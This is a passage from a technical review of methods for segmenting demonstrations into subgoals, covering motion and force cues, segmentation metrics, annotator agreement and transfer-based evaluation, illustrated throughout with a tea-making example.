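Su and Swallow also measured how much the image changed in each second and whether the actor touched or let go of an object. These features made key presses more likely, but they explained only about 4% of the variation in where students marked events. Adding the times when students had marked action and goal changes raised this to 15%. When the actor let go of something, students were less likely to mark a goal change than an action change or an event boundary. A system that uses the gripper opening to detect goal changes may therefore place them at different moments than a human viewer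 would.

These are still viewers' judgements about goals. The actors had a rough script, but the analysis measured how well the students' judgements matched one another and the visible features, and it included no reports from the actors about when their goals had changed.

### Why motion is still evidence

Defenders of motion-based methods can reply that the four cases are unusual. People normally change their actions when their goals change, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes actions and goals very difficult to separate. For example, someone who has finished with the milk puts it down and reaches for the sugar. A method that finds where she puts things down will therefore find many of her subgoals, even though it has no information about milk or sugar.

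The tea recording has seven changes of step in 75 seconds, so a second chosen at random has about a 9% chance of containing one. The gripper rule places 23 boundaries, and seven of them (30%) correspond to a change of step. By this rough estimate, a change of step is about three times as likely at a gripper boundary as in a random second. The boundaries are therefore useful evidence, but the remaining 16 need another explanation.

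The features of movement an algorithm uses also matter. Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011), in *The shape of action*, note that physical movement increases at the boundaries people perceive. In one study they cite, more of the actor's joints were moving at boundaries than within units. This seems to conflict with a rule that places boundaries where the hand is nearly still. Both could be right if the hand comes to rest on the counter just before the whole body turns towards the fridge, but a rule based on increased movement would then place the boundary slightly later.

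Movement may even help with the first of the four cases, because two actions that look the same may differ in small ways. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, found that observers could detect intention in simple actions from a subset of the movement's features, and did so more easily on trials that expressed those features more strongly. The woman might therefore hold the kettle a little differently when she is only rinsing the mug.

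Those differences may be hard to use outside a controlled experiment. Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, showed 30 people more natural scenes of someone grasping an object either to drink or to move it. They found only "anecdotal" evidence, a statistical term for very weak evidence, that viewers could tell the two apart. Even if the differences exist, an algorithm that reduces movement to an open or closed grip and an average speed discards most of them.

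### What grip and force can reveal

The reply is strongest for AC-VLA, because its tasks mostly involve picking something up and putting it somewhere. A language model divides an instruction such as "put the cream cheese on the stove" into picking up the cream cheese and placing it on the stove. The rule for grip and speed then finds where the first step ends and the second begins. A robot must close its gripper on the cheese before it can carry it, so this contact event is almost the subgoal itself.

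However, the goal comes from the instruction, which a person wrote, and the gripper's movement only helps to show when that goal applies. If the instruction were "make a cup of tea" and the language model guessed wrongly why the woman had picked up the kettle, the gripper's movement could not correct the guess. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may describe ambiguous instructions inaccurately, and that these errors could affect how the recording is divided.

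Adding the divided recordings to the training data raised the robot's success on new combinations of familiar objects and places from 35.5% to 51.6% on one set of 20 tasks and from 46.6% to 67.5% on another. The full system reached 64.2% and 73.3%, but it also hid the wrist camera's view during training while the gripper was closed, so segmentation accounts for only part of that gain. Training on the divided recordings alone lowered success on familiar tasks from 97.4% to 61.4%.

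Peng and colleagues did not check the boundaries against human labels. The results suggest the pieces were good enough to learn from, but can't show that each boundary fell where the demonstrator's goal changed. If a demonstrator dropped the cheese and picked it up again, the grip would change twice more while her goal stayed the same.

Other tasks have stages in which the gripper hardly moves. In *TacUMI*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied people fitting a cable into three clips with a pair of handheld grippers. The person grasps the cable, stretches it and then pushes it into a clip. The gripper's position barely changes during the stretching, so a rule based on movement could easily miss the start of that stage.

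Cheng and colleagues therefore added a sensor that records how the fingertip surface deforms and another that measures force and torque at the wrist. They trained a neural network on labelled recordings to assign each frame to one of five states: idle, grasped, under a linear force, under torque, and released. They tested it on new handheld recordings and on recordings of two robots that people controlled remotely. The table shows the share of frames that their best type of network labelled correctly.

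| Sensors | Handheld recordings | Robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 76.1% | 22.9% |
| Camera and gripper position | 81.7% | 46.9% |
| Camera and force | 86.3% | 66.1% |
| Camera and touch | 90.8% | 74.7% |
| Camera, touch and force | 93.6% | 91.6% |
| All four | 94.0% | 91.0% |

Once the network had touch and force data, gripper position made almost no difference. Some changes of goal that seem to involve no change of motion can therefore be detected with a different sensor. If the tea maker stopped resting the spoon against the mug and began pressing it down on the teabag, a force sensor might detect the change even if the camera did not.

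Changes in force create false boundaries too. When people pulled, locked or released the trigger of the handheld gripper, the force signal changed sharply for reasons unrelated to the cable. Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to find those moments and replaced the readings with random noise resembling the sensor's resting signal. To do that, they had to know in advance which forces were part of the task.

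Cheng and colleagues also chose the five states themselves, and the network learned them from labels. They avoided unsupervised clustering because they thought it might divide the task ambiguously or inconsistently. The high accuracy shows that touch and force reliably indicate predefined states, but not that an algorithm would discover those states from the signals or that the people fitting the cable thought of the task in those terms.

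Even a perfect record of the forces would leave some goals ambiguous. A person might pull on the cable to remove slack or to check that the last clip is holding, and both could require the same pull. Observing where she looks or asking her might help identify her goal.

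## Agreement with human-labelled boundaries

Researchers often check a decomposition by asking someone to watch the recording and mark where each step ends, then scoring the algorithm on how closely it reproduces those marks. They call this person a third-party annotator if she is not the demonstrator. A high score means the algorithm divides the recording much as an observer would, which is at best indirect evidence of what the demonstrator intended. The score also depends heavily on how researchers calculate it.

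### How the scores work

Suppose the camera films the tea maker on another morning, also for 75 seconds. An annotator divides the new clip into filling the kettle (0–10 s), preparing the mug (10–25 s), brewing (25–40 s), adding milk and sugar (40–60 s) and stirring (60–75 s). The reference boundaries are at 10, 25, 40 and 60 seconds. An algorithm places its boundaries at 11, 24, 33, 47 and 60 seconds, which gives six segments.

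Precision, recall and F1, the measures used earlier to test LOVE's boundaries, depend on the *tolerance*, which is how close a predicted boundary must be to a reference boundary to count as a match. Each boundary can count towards only one match. If there are $m$ matches, $p$ predicted boundaries and $r$ reference boundaries, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{p + r}$$

With a tolerance of 2 seconds, the boundaries at 11, 24 and 60 seconds match, so F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. With a tolerance of 8 seconds, either 33 or 47 can also match the reference boundary at 40, and F1 rises to 8/9, or 0.89.

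Suppose someone who has never seen the clip cuts it into five equal parts, at 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds. Only the last cut is within 2 seconds of a reference boundary, so F1 is 0.25. But all four are within 8 seconds, so at the looser tolerance F1 is 1.00, which is higher than the algorithm's score.

Boundary F1 is also unaffected by labels. An algorithm that called the brewing "stirring" would get the same score.

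*Frame accuracy* does depend on labels, because it is the share of frames labelled correctly. Many algorithms produce only numbered clusters, so researchers first have to decide which cluster stands for which label. They usually use *Hungarian matching*, which finds the one-to-one pairing of clusters and labels with the greatest total overlap. If each of the algorithm's six segments is its own cluster, the best pairing leaves out the segment from 33 to 47 seconds. The other five agree with the reference for 59 of the 75 seconds, so frame accuracy is 79%.

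The matching gives clusters names that the algorithm never had. It can also lower the score of a reasonable grouping. If an algorithm clusters the pour that rinses the mug with the pour that brews the tea, the cluster can have only one name, so one of the pours will count as an error. Frame accuracy gives most weight to long steps, and it hardly changes if the algorithm interrupts the stirring with a dozen stray one-frame segments.

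*Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the time two segments share by the total time they cover. The annotator's brewing segment runs from 25 to 40 seconds and the algorithm's from 24 to 33. They share 8 seconds and together cover 16, so the IoU is 0.5. Averaging over the annotator's five steps gives every step equal weight, however short, but the algorithm's unmatched segment does not directly lower the average.

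The *edit score* compares the order of the labels and ignores their timing. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of labels into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. The algorithm produced six segments, one too many, so it scores 0.83. An algorithm could get a perfect edit score by listing the steps in the right order, even if it assigned 70 of the 75 seconds to stirring.

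| Measure | Algorithm | Five equal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary F1, 2-second tolerance | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Boundary F1, 8-second tolerance | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Frame accuracy after matching | 79% | 80% |
| Mean IoU after matching | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Edit score after matching | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The equal parts do better on three of the five measures. Knowing that there were five steps gave whoever made them some advantage, but many algorithms also receive the number of steps in advance.

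### Baselines that never see the video

The same thing happens on real benchmarks. In *Generic Event Boundary Detection*, Shou, Lei and colleagues (2021) had algorithms find the moments where people naturally divide a video, without a list of actions to look for. Their benchmark, Kinetics-GEBD, has about 55,000 online clips, most of them around ten seconds long. They tested a simple method that places boundaries where the next few frames are hard to predict from the last few. As a baseline, they gave each video the boundaries that this method had found in a different video.

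With a tolerance of 5% of the clip, or half a second, the method scored 0.396 and the swapped answers scored 0.336. With a tolerance of 50%, the scores were 0.564 and 0.561, so looking at the right video made almost no difference. On a separate set of sports videos, the scores were still far apart at 50%, at 0.615 and 0.384. A loose tolerance can therefore still separate the method from the swapped answers on some datasets, but readers need the swapped-answer baseline to tell when it does.

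*Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger test on 13 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. It paired predicted segments with hand-marked ones by Hungarian matching, counted a pair as correct if its IoU exceeded 0.5, and calculated F1 over segments. Boundaries placed automatically from changes between frames scored 0.76, compared with 0.25 for the same number of evenly spaced boundaries. The automatic method had clearly detected something in the video that the annotators had also noticed.

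### How far annotators agree

A score of 0.76 is a stronger result if two human annotators would score 0.80 against each other than if they would score 0.99. Most early datasets had only one annotation per video, so they did not allow this comparison.

Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017), in *Trespassing the Boundaries*, examined three datasets of people handling objects, filmed from their own point of view. The boundaries of pouring differed between the datasets. In one, the segment was tight around the pour. In another, it began when some oil was already in the pan. In the third, it included picking up the container and putting it down. What a label covered also varied within a dataset. Two segments labelled "cut pepper" lasted 3 and 80 seconds, because one showed a single slice and the other showed someone picking up the knife and slicing the whole pepper.

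Moltisanti and colleagues then asked five people to mark the start and end of the same actions, telling them only the name of each action. The average IoU between two annotators was 0.63, the same as for two ten-second intervals that start about 2.3 seconds apart.

Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta (2017), in *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?*, had online workers re-annotate two datasets. Average agreement with the original labels was 72.5% IoU for Charades, which shows everyday activities at home, and 58.7% for MultiTHUMOS, which shows sport. In Charades, the typical error was 0.9 seconds at the start of an activity and 1.4 seconds at the end. In contrast, the skating trainers in Levine and colleagues' study agreed more closely about endings than beginnings. Neither pattern is likely to hold for every kind of action, since it may be harder to say when someone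 has finished watching television than when a skater has finished a jump, which ends with a landing.

People agreed more on longer activities, and more on the middle of an activity than on its boundaries. When Sigurdsson and colleagues excluded a zone around each boundary, agreement on Charades rose from 72.5% to 79.8%.

Agreement is lower when annotators have to find an activity from a sentence. In *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval* (2020), annotators marked the part of a video that matched a description, and each description received five answers. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2022) report in *Video Activity Localisation with Uncertainties in Temporal Boundary* that only 42% of those answers on one dataset and 35% on another agreed with an IoU of at least 0.5. Sometimes the sentence fitted several moments, as when gymnasts practised the same jump repeatedly.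 In an example Huang and colleagues give from the original labels, one segment for putting on shoes begins when the person puts down a box and another when the person sits on a sofa.

The new annotators in the 2020 study matched the original labels no better than the best models did, and sometimes worse. The models had probably learned the original annotators' labelling habits, which the new annotators had no way of knowing. If so, an algorithm can beat human agreement on a benchmark by learning how a particular group of people marks videos, without understanding a task such as putting on shoes as well as people do.

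### The same annotations, judged strict or loose

For Kinetics-GEBD, Shou and colleagues collected about five annotations per clip. They measured consistency by scoring one annotator's boundaries against another's, averaging F1 over tolerances from 0.2 to 1 second. Most clips scored above 0.5, which they describe as a decent degree of consensus. *GEB+* (2022), a related benchmark, uses a similar measure and reports "very high consistency" because over 92% of its annotations scored above 0.4.

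Kang and colleagues found weaker agreement in the Kinetics-GEBD annotations. They divided each clip into 20 bins and noted which bins each annotator had put a boundary in. Fleiss' kappa was 0.294, where 0 means people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree.

Both figures can be right. Annotations have 4.77 boundaries on average. With a tolerance of 1 second either side, these can cover 9.5 seconds of a ten-second clip, so a boundary placed at random will usually match one of them. F1 does not correct for these chance matches, while kappa does. Kappa on bins can also understate agreement, because two boundaries a tenth of a second apart count as a disagreement if they fall on opposite sides of a bin's edge.

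People disagree about boundaries even when they don't have to choose a time. Kang and colleagues also asked ten people to accept or reject each of 100 proposed boundaries, and kappa was 0.345. They all agreed on 23 proposals and split five to five on 13. The proposals were not a random sample, because half were ones a vision-language model had accepted and half were ones it had rejected. Still, the annotators differed in how closely they matched the majority of the others, with individual kappas from 0.25 to 0.53.

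### How a shared rule raises agreement

Moltisanti and colleagues got annotators to agree much more by borrowing from the Rubicon model, a psychological account of action. In the model, a person first settles on a goal, then plans what to do in a *pre-actional phase*, and enters an *actional phase* when she starts acting to achieve the goal.

Annotators can't see planning, so Moltisanti and colleagues redefined the phases in terms of movement. Their pre-actional phase is the last preliminary motion the action requires, and their actional phase is the motion that directly achieves the goal. When someone cuts a pepper, fetching the knife falls outside both phases, moving the knife towards the pepper is pre-actional, and slicing is actional. The segment runs from the start of the first phase to the end of the second.

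When a new group of annotators labelled the same actions using these definitions, the average IoU between two annotators rose from 0.63 to 0.83, and the standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.11. For two ten-second intervals, that increase in the average corresponds to the offset shrinking from about 2.3 seconds to about 0.9.

In the original tea recording, one annotator might start "add milk" at second 50, when the woman turns towards the carton, and another at second 53, when she starts pouring. With the Rubicon rule, both would probably choose second 52, when she has picked up the carton and begins to move it towards the mug. They would agree more closely, but they would know no more about why she wanted milk or whether she thought of adding it as a separate step.

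The annotators in both groups also knew the name of the action before they started, so they only had to work out when the person was doing it, not what she was trying to do. The rise therefore shows that people can apply a common rule in much the same way, but not that the rule brought them closer to the demonstrator's own boundaries, since nobody asked the demonstrators.

Students applied the rule without help, but only a quarter of the online workers could answer two questions checking that they understood the phases. Moltisanti and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule does not set the level of detail, so slicing a tomato could be labelled as one long cut or several short ones.

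Researchers still have a practical reason to want consistent labels. When Moltisanti and colleagues shifted the start and end of each test segment in one dataset by up to two seconds, a network's accuracy at recognising actions fell from 93.5% to 83.8%. When they relabelled another dataset with the Rubicon rule, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.6%. Both results measure how well a machine recognises actions, and a consistent but arbitrary rule might also have helped.

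### Segments that come from the instructions

Instructions can affect which boundaries people mark as well as where they place them. In Su and Swallow's study, for example, students marked far more boundaries when asked to identify changes of action than when asked to identify changes of goal.

Shou and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their guidelines. A long jump can be one event, a run followed by a jump and a landing, or a series of footsteps, and they accept all three as legitimate. To keep annotators at a similar level of detail, they asked for boundaries "1 level deeper" than the event shown in the whole clip and gave examples. New annotators practised on five batches of 100 videos and received feedback, including on whether they had marked too much or too little detail. Annotators trained this way will agree more with each other, whether or not the long jumper thinks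 of her run-up as a separate step.

Under the guidelines, annotators also mark boundaries that have nothing to do with anyone's goal, such as cuts between camera shots, new people coming into view and sudden changes in brightness. Changes of action account for 63.6% of the boundaries. An algorithm that matched the rest perfectly would do well on the task Shou and colleagues set, but some of those boundaries result from how the video was edited.

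In an appendix to *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), Ji, Chen and colleagues describe recordings in which an operator remotely controls a two-armed robot to put three wooden vegetables into matching slots in a puzzle board. Annotators label each placement and each "return arm to home pose" as a segment. A recording has four to six segments, depending on whether the operator returned to the home position between placements.

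Two operators could therefore follow the same instruction, place the same three pieces in the same order and end up with different reference decompositions. An algorithm that reported only the three placements would find every step that contributes to solving the puzzle, but it would get an edit score of 0.75 against the shorter list and 0.50 against the longer one.

The operator probably means to bring the arm home. If asked why, she might say that it gets the robot ready for the next piece, or that she was told to do it. But returning the arm is not a subgoal of filling the board in the way that placing the corn is. Ji and colleagues had a sensible reason for labelling the returns, because they wanted training clips that began from the same pose. They used the returns to find suitable clips, then left the returns out of the training data.

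Ji and colleagues also checked the labels against the robot's joint angles, because some annotations recorded a return home when the arm had not reached its home position. Of 1,726 candidate clips, 15 failed the check. This corrected the labels for where the arm was, which was what they needed. In a study of intention, the same check could remove a correct label, since an operator who started to return the arm and stopped short may have intended a full return.

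Other conventions determine how annotators label the time between steps. *RoboAtom* (2026) assigns the grasp to a "pick" segment and the release to a "place" segment, and lets either segment include time spent hovering or holding still. Adjacent segments must touch, and annotators should not split off tiny transitions. If the tea maker held the milk carton in mid-air to listen to the news, the pause could become part of picking up the milk. This avoids the false boundary that a motion-based method might place there, but only because of the labelling rule, regardless of what she was doing during the pause.

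Some annotators also see the signals that motion-based algorithms use. In *HINT* (2026), annotators place boundaries on video and can consult the robot's joint positions and effort as supporting evidence. The annotation tool in *HELP* (2026) can suggest boundaries based on the robot's movement, which annotators then keep, move or delete. If an annotator accepts most of these suggestions, a motion-based algorithm will score well against the resulting labels partly because they were themselves derived from movement.

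A protocol can do more to separate intended steps from executed ones. In *HEIR* (2026), a person makes a request to a robot, and annotators write down the plan they could infer before the robot starts. They separately list the steps the robot carries out, which may differ if, for example, something was out of reach. For tea, the first list might contain "add milk", while the second might also include a trip to the fridge for a new carton. The plan is still the annotators' inference, but an unplanned step doesn't automatically become part of it.

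### When observers are probably right

For steps such as "add milk" or "fill the mug", agreement among annotators is still good evidence of what the demonstrator intended. When she tips a milk carton over a mug, almost anyone who has seen tea made knows what she is trying to do, and she would almost certainly agree with them. People rely on such judgements all day, such as when they hold a door for someone, and a method that treated them all as doubtful would be useless.

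The accuracy of a majority label depends on whether the annotators' judgements are independent. Suppose each of five annotators has an 80% chance of identifying a subgoal correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If all five rely on the same assumption, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will be right only 80% of the time, the same as one annotator.

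Annotators would all be wrong about the rinse in the original recording if they assumed that people rinse mugs to clean them. Five such annotators would agree perfectly on the label "clean the mug", even though the woman was rinsing from habit. Adding fifty more annotators with the same assumption would not correct the label.

Agreement between annotators is also weaker evidence of how steps fit together than of what the steps are. Shou and colleagues found that the level of detail was the main source of ambiguity in their annotations, and people can describe the same action correctly at several levels. Annotators may agree that brewing is one step because of a guideline or a common way of talking about tea. To find out whether the tea maker also treats it as one step, researchers would need evidence from her, such as boundaries she marks herself or what she says as she works.

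### Reporting disagreement

A single agreement score mixes together disagreements that have different consequences. Two annotators of the original tea recording might differ in all of these ways:

| Disagreement | Annotator A | Annotator B | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Filling the kettle ends at 11 s, when the jug is down | It ends at 14 s, after she presses the switch | The difference in seconds |
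| Grouping | "Brew" runs from 22 to 50 s | Teabag in, water in and teabag out are separate steps | Whether one list of boundaries contains the other |
| Purpose | She rinses the mug to clean it | She rinses the mug to warm it | Each label and how many people chose it |

Boundary F1 penalises the first two disagreements without distinguishing them, and does not detect the third. But it is hard to replace with a measure that allows different groupings. Shou and colleagues tried one, but it gave similar scores to good and bad answers because it could count a wrong boundary as a finer division of a correct segment. Reporting a separate score for grouping alongside F1 would avoid relying on either one alone.

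Shou and colleagues compare an algorithm with each annotator in turn and keep the highest F1. This is a fair way to allow for several correct divisions, but it gives the algorithm about five chances to match someone. Human scores should also be calculated this way, by scoring each annotator against the best match among the others. Comparing the algorithm's score with the average agreement between pairs of annotators would make the algorithm look better than it is.

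A report of annotator agreement should include the instructions, any training and the videos that the researchers excluded. Shou and colleagues dropped clips with a consistency score below 0.3 or fewer than three annotations. This removed only about 1% of clips, so it cannot explain much of the agreement they found. The practice batches may explain more, and readers can consider this only because the paper describes those batches.

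Researchers can compare algorithms even when annotators disagree about boundaries. When Sigurdsson and colleagues ignored the ambiguous zones around boundaries, the accuracy of the leading methods rose by about one percentage point and their ranking stayed the same. Disagreement about purpose needs more care, because a majority vote could discard the correct explanation. If three annotators write "clean the mug" and two write "warm the mug", the dataset should keep all five labels.

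## Performance on new tasks as evidence

Researchers can also judge a decomposition by giving the extracted skills to a robot or a program and measuring how quickly it learns a new task. The argument is that skills that speed up learning probably match the real subtasks.

Good performance on a new task can be evidence that a robot learned the steps the demonstrator intended, but only to the extent that mismatched skills would have done worse, which depends on the task. For example, a robot that has learned to boil water as a separate step can do it for tea, coffee or soup, while a robot that learned half of that step joined to half of the next would struggle.

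Suppose a robot learns two skills from the end of the tea recording, which was split halfway through pouring the milk. The first skill lifts out the teabag and pours half the milk, and the second pours the rest and adds the sugar. Running them in order makes exactly the tea the woman made, so the bad split only becomes apparent when someone asks for black tea with sugar and the robot can't use either skill because both pour milk.

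### Three objects and five

Jiang and colleagues tested LOVE, their compression method, in this way on the grid where an agent collects objects. The demonstrations all involved three objects. A new agent then had to learn to collect either three or five of the six objects on its grid in a set order, within 50 steps. At each decision it could take one ordinary action, such as moving one cell, or run a learned skill to its end. With dense rewards, the agent earned a point for each correct object. With sparse rewards, it earned a single point after collecting them all in the right order.

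The most informative method to compare with LOVE is DDO with skills of at least three steps. DDO's skill boundaries matched the object pickups far less well than LOVE's, because its skills moved towards objects but stopped at seemingly random places.

| New task | LOVE | DDO, at least three steps per skill |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects, either reward | Learned quickly | Learned about as quickly |
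| Five objects, dense rewards | Learned quickly | Needed over eight times as many steps |
| Five objects, sparse rewards | Scored well | Never scored |
| Four blocks in a 3D version, sparse rewards | Nearly perfect | Made progress, but far more slowly |

The demonstrations for the 3D version showed only two blocks, so it also asked for more than the agent had seen.

The three-object results alone give no reason to think that LOVE's segments were closer to the program's subgoals. With three objects, moving roughly towards them was good enough. With five, the agent has an average of 10 steps per object instead of about 17, and any weakness in its skills reduces its chance of success more because it must make more correct pickups in a row. For example, if DDO's skills made each pickup half as likely, three correct pickups in a row would be an eighth as likely, and five would be one thirty-second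 as likely. With sparse rewards, the agent learns nothing about the task until it happens to complete the whole sequence.

With the same minimum length, the boundaries from VTA, the other likelihood-based method, were about as inaccurate as DDO's, but its skills were no better than having no skills. The two decompositions therefore differed greatly in usefulness even though they matched the subgoals about equally badly.

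Even the five-object task doesn't test the whole decomposition. LOVE's skills differed mainly in direction, not in the kind of object they collected. This didn't limit the new agent, because each task specified which object to fetch next and the agent could learn which skill would reach it. The task rewarded skills that ended at the right moment, whether or not they represented the kind of object the program was collecting.

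### Cutting demonstrations to suit the robot

Some robots use a vision-language model to plan and a separate low-level policy to move the arm. The planner issues short instructions, such as "pick up the cube", which the policy carries out. To train the planner on a new task, engineers need demonstrations divided into steps that the policy can handle. *RDD* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this requirement to decide where to divide them.

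For each possible segment $I$, their method finds the most similar segment $\tilde I$ in the data that trained the policy. It then chooses the division $P$ with the highest total score:

$$J(P) = \sum_{I \in P} |I|\,\text{sim}(I, \tilde I), \qquad \text{sim}(I, \tilde I) = -\left[\delta(I, \tilde I) + \alpha\left|1 - \frac{|I|}{|\tilde I|}\right|\right]$$

Here $|I|$ is the segment's duration, $\delta$ measures how much the two segments' opening and closing images differ, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for a difference in duration. The formula doesn't include the demonstrator's goals. It also doesn't favor any level of detail, since splitting a segment into parts leaves the total score unchanged if the segment and its parts all resemble the training data equally well.

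Yan and colleagues trained the planner on three demonstrations of each task and measured how often the robot succeeded on 13 simulated tasks.

| How they divided the demonstrations | Average success |
|---|---|
| No training on these tasks | 52.6% |
| Ten equal parts | 71.3% |
| UVD, which looks for changes in image features | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% |
| RDD | 74.9% |
| "Expert" | 75.1% |

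The "Expert" was a rule, not a person. It ends a step when the gripper opens or closes or when the arm stops. The same rule had divided the policy's training data, which may be why it performed best. None of these conditions used segments marked by people, so the success rates don't measure how RDD compares with human segmentation.

Splitting recordings into ten equal parts, regardless of their content, raised success by 18.7 points, while RDD raised it by 22.3. Training the planner on the task with arbitrary cuts therefore accounts for about 84% of RDD's gain. The remaining 3.6 points are uncertain because results varied by 5 to 7 points across the ten runs.

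Even a large advantage would show only that RDD fits the learner. Suppose two robots learn from the tea recording, one already trained on short movements, such as grasping and tilting, and the other on whole steps, such as adding milk. RDD would divide the recording finely for the first robot and coarsely for the second, and might be right both times. The woman's subgoals would be the same in both cases, because they can't depend on which robot later learns from the recording.

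Yan and colleagues say that RDD should help the planner use skills the policy already has, whether or not those skills are the best ones. In a separate test on real recordings of a robot in a supermarket, they compared its segments with reference labels. RDD's average IoU was 0.706, against 0.506 for UVD. But RDD had access to 152 other recordings of the same task, which would let it pick up the labelling convention. On recordings that included unfamiliar steps, a modified version of RDD reached 0.630 at its best setting and UVD reached 0.598.

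### Grouped steps for a software agent

A decomposition can help even when the learner already has every action in the right order. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* tested this on 85 tasks in Google Slides. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, got a description of each task. In four of the five conditions it also got a demonstration, with the same actions presented differently in each condition. The agent attempted each task three times per condition and passed if it succeeded at least twice.

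The format made little difference on the 42 tasks with precise descriptions, where between 85.7% and 88.1% of tasks passed in every condition. The table gives the results for the other 43 tasks, which had vague descriptions such as "make this slide look more professional". Its run totals are summed from the paper's task-by-task data.

| What the agent received | Tasks passed, of 43 | Successful runs, of 129 |
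|---|---|---|
| Description only | 33 (76.7%) | 102 |
| Flat list of actions | 37 (86.0%) | 110 |
| Flat list with a type for each action | 37 (86.0%) | 111 |
| Actions grouped under named subgoals | 39 (90.7%) | 115 |
| Groups, plus conditions and parameters | 39 (90.7%) | 113 |

The paper concludes that grouping drives the improvement, but its significant result (p = 0.031) compares the full grouped format with no demonstration. The flat list is a fairer comparison. The same six tasks failed without a demonstration and passed with one, whether the list was flat or grouped. Results for the two formats differ on only two vague tasks, which the agent passed every time without a demonstration, failed with the flat list, and passed again with the groups. Grouping may have stopped the demonstration from confusing the agent, but two tasks would change in the same direction by chance half the time.

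Even a clearer result would be weak evidence of what the demonstrators intended. A fixed rule created the subgoals, starting a new one when, for example, the user moved to another part of the screen or switched from navigating to typing. No condition deliberately split the actions in the wrong places, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of correct groups from the benefit of having any groups. Yan and colleagues' experiment used ten equal parts as that kind of control, and they did surprisingly well.

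The scoring was also lenient about what the demonstrator intended. For the task of making a title and subtitle consistent, the evaluator accepted any font size and weight as long as the two matched, so an agent could pass with a size or weight the demonstrator would not have wanted.

### Gains that need no demonstrator

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error to choose among extended behaviours as well as single actions. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview of the field, explains that this can speed up learning by helping agents explore more effectively, trace delayed results back to the decisions that caused them, and reuse skills in new situations. The first two benefits can occur even if the skills don't match anyone's subgoals.

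An agent explores better when it sticks with a behaviour because it travels further. A walker who takes 100 one-metre steps, each in a random direction, typically ends up about 10 metres away. If she keeps each random direction for ten steps, she typically ends up about 32 metres away. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for DDO, whose skills probably helped exploration because they moved the agent towards objects.

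Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the effects of hierarchy in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* Their agents controlled a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents succeeded on tasks where non-hierarchical ones made almost no progress. The agents learned without demonstrations, so there were no intended subtasks for the hierarchy to match.

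Nachum and colleagues then built two simpler systems without a hierarchy. One switched between an agent that pursued the reward and an agent that headed for random places. The other trained five agents to pursue the reward and let a randomly chosen one take control for several steps at a time. Each system matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. In another experiment, an ordinary agent learned partly from the hierarchical agent's experience. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on all but one task, provided it added up rewards over several steps when judging an action.

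They did not test transfer to new tasks, where they say hierarchy might help more. Their results still show that a large gain can come from persistence alone.

Later work found that exploration can't fully explain the advantage of hierarchical methods. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, studied agents that learn only from existing recordings and never explore. On one maze task, a hierarchical method succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a similar non-hierarchical method.

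Part of the reason is that distant goals give a very faint signal. Suppose a reward of 1 loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. Wasting a step reduces that value by 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away but by only 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away, a reduction that errors in the agent's estimates can easily hide. With a subgoal 10 steps away, the reduction is about 140 times larger. Zhou and Kao also found that recorded actions tend to be better for reaching nearby states than distant ones, which makes good examples easier to find.

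They used both findings to train a single policy without a hierarchy. Its subgoals were states that the recording reached some steps later, with more weight on those that made more progress towards the goal. Across 20 datasets, this policy never fell more than three points below the hierarchical method and was often far ahead. In the tea recording, such a subgoal might be wherever the woman's hand and the mug were two seconds later, which could help a robot a great deal even though she never had it in mind.

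A decomposition can also match what the demonstrator intended and still transfer badly. Liu and Jing point out in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that extended subtasks help agents explore, but having to finish each one can restrict how they act and learn. A robot that correctly learned "brew the tea" as one unit but couldn't interrupt it when the teabag tore might do worse than a robot with no units. That failure would come from how the robot runs the skill, not from a mistake about what the woman was doing.

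### Changing the scene

A better test of the demonstrator's intention would change the scene so that pursuing the inferred subgoal and repeating the original motion lead to different outcomes. The demonstrator would also have to act in the new scene, because a robot's performance there shows only what the robot has learned.

LOVE's grid would be a convenient place to start. Suppose the demonstration program has to collect a tree above it, and there is a diamond to its right. If the experimenter swaps the two objects, the program goes right, because its subgoal is the tree. A skill that mostly collects objects above the agent would go up and take the diamond. Jiang and colleagues did not run this test, but LOVE's skills would probably fail it.

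For the tea maker, the changes could be small.

| Claimed subgoal | Change to the kitchen | If she is pursuing the subgoal | If she is repeating the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk in the mug | The milk and a carton of orange juice swap places | She takes the milk from its new place | She pours the juice |
| Sweet tea | Someone has already put sugar in the mug, and she knows it | She leaves out the cube | She adds it as usual |
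| A clean or warm mug | She takes the mug straight from a hot dishwasher | She goes straight to the teabag | She rinses the mug |

The researchers should write down what each decomposition predicts before the demonstrator enters the kitchen. Suppose the milk has been moved, and someone who wants it would take it from the new place nine times in ten, while someone repeating a motion would do so one time in ten. If she takes the milk, the likelihood ratio is nine in favour of getting milk being her subgoal. In LOVE's three-object task, good and bad boundaries led to learning at about the same speed, so the equivalent ratio was close to one.

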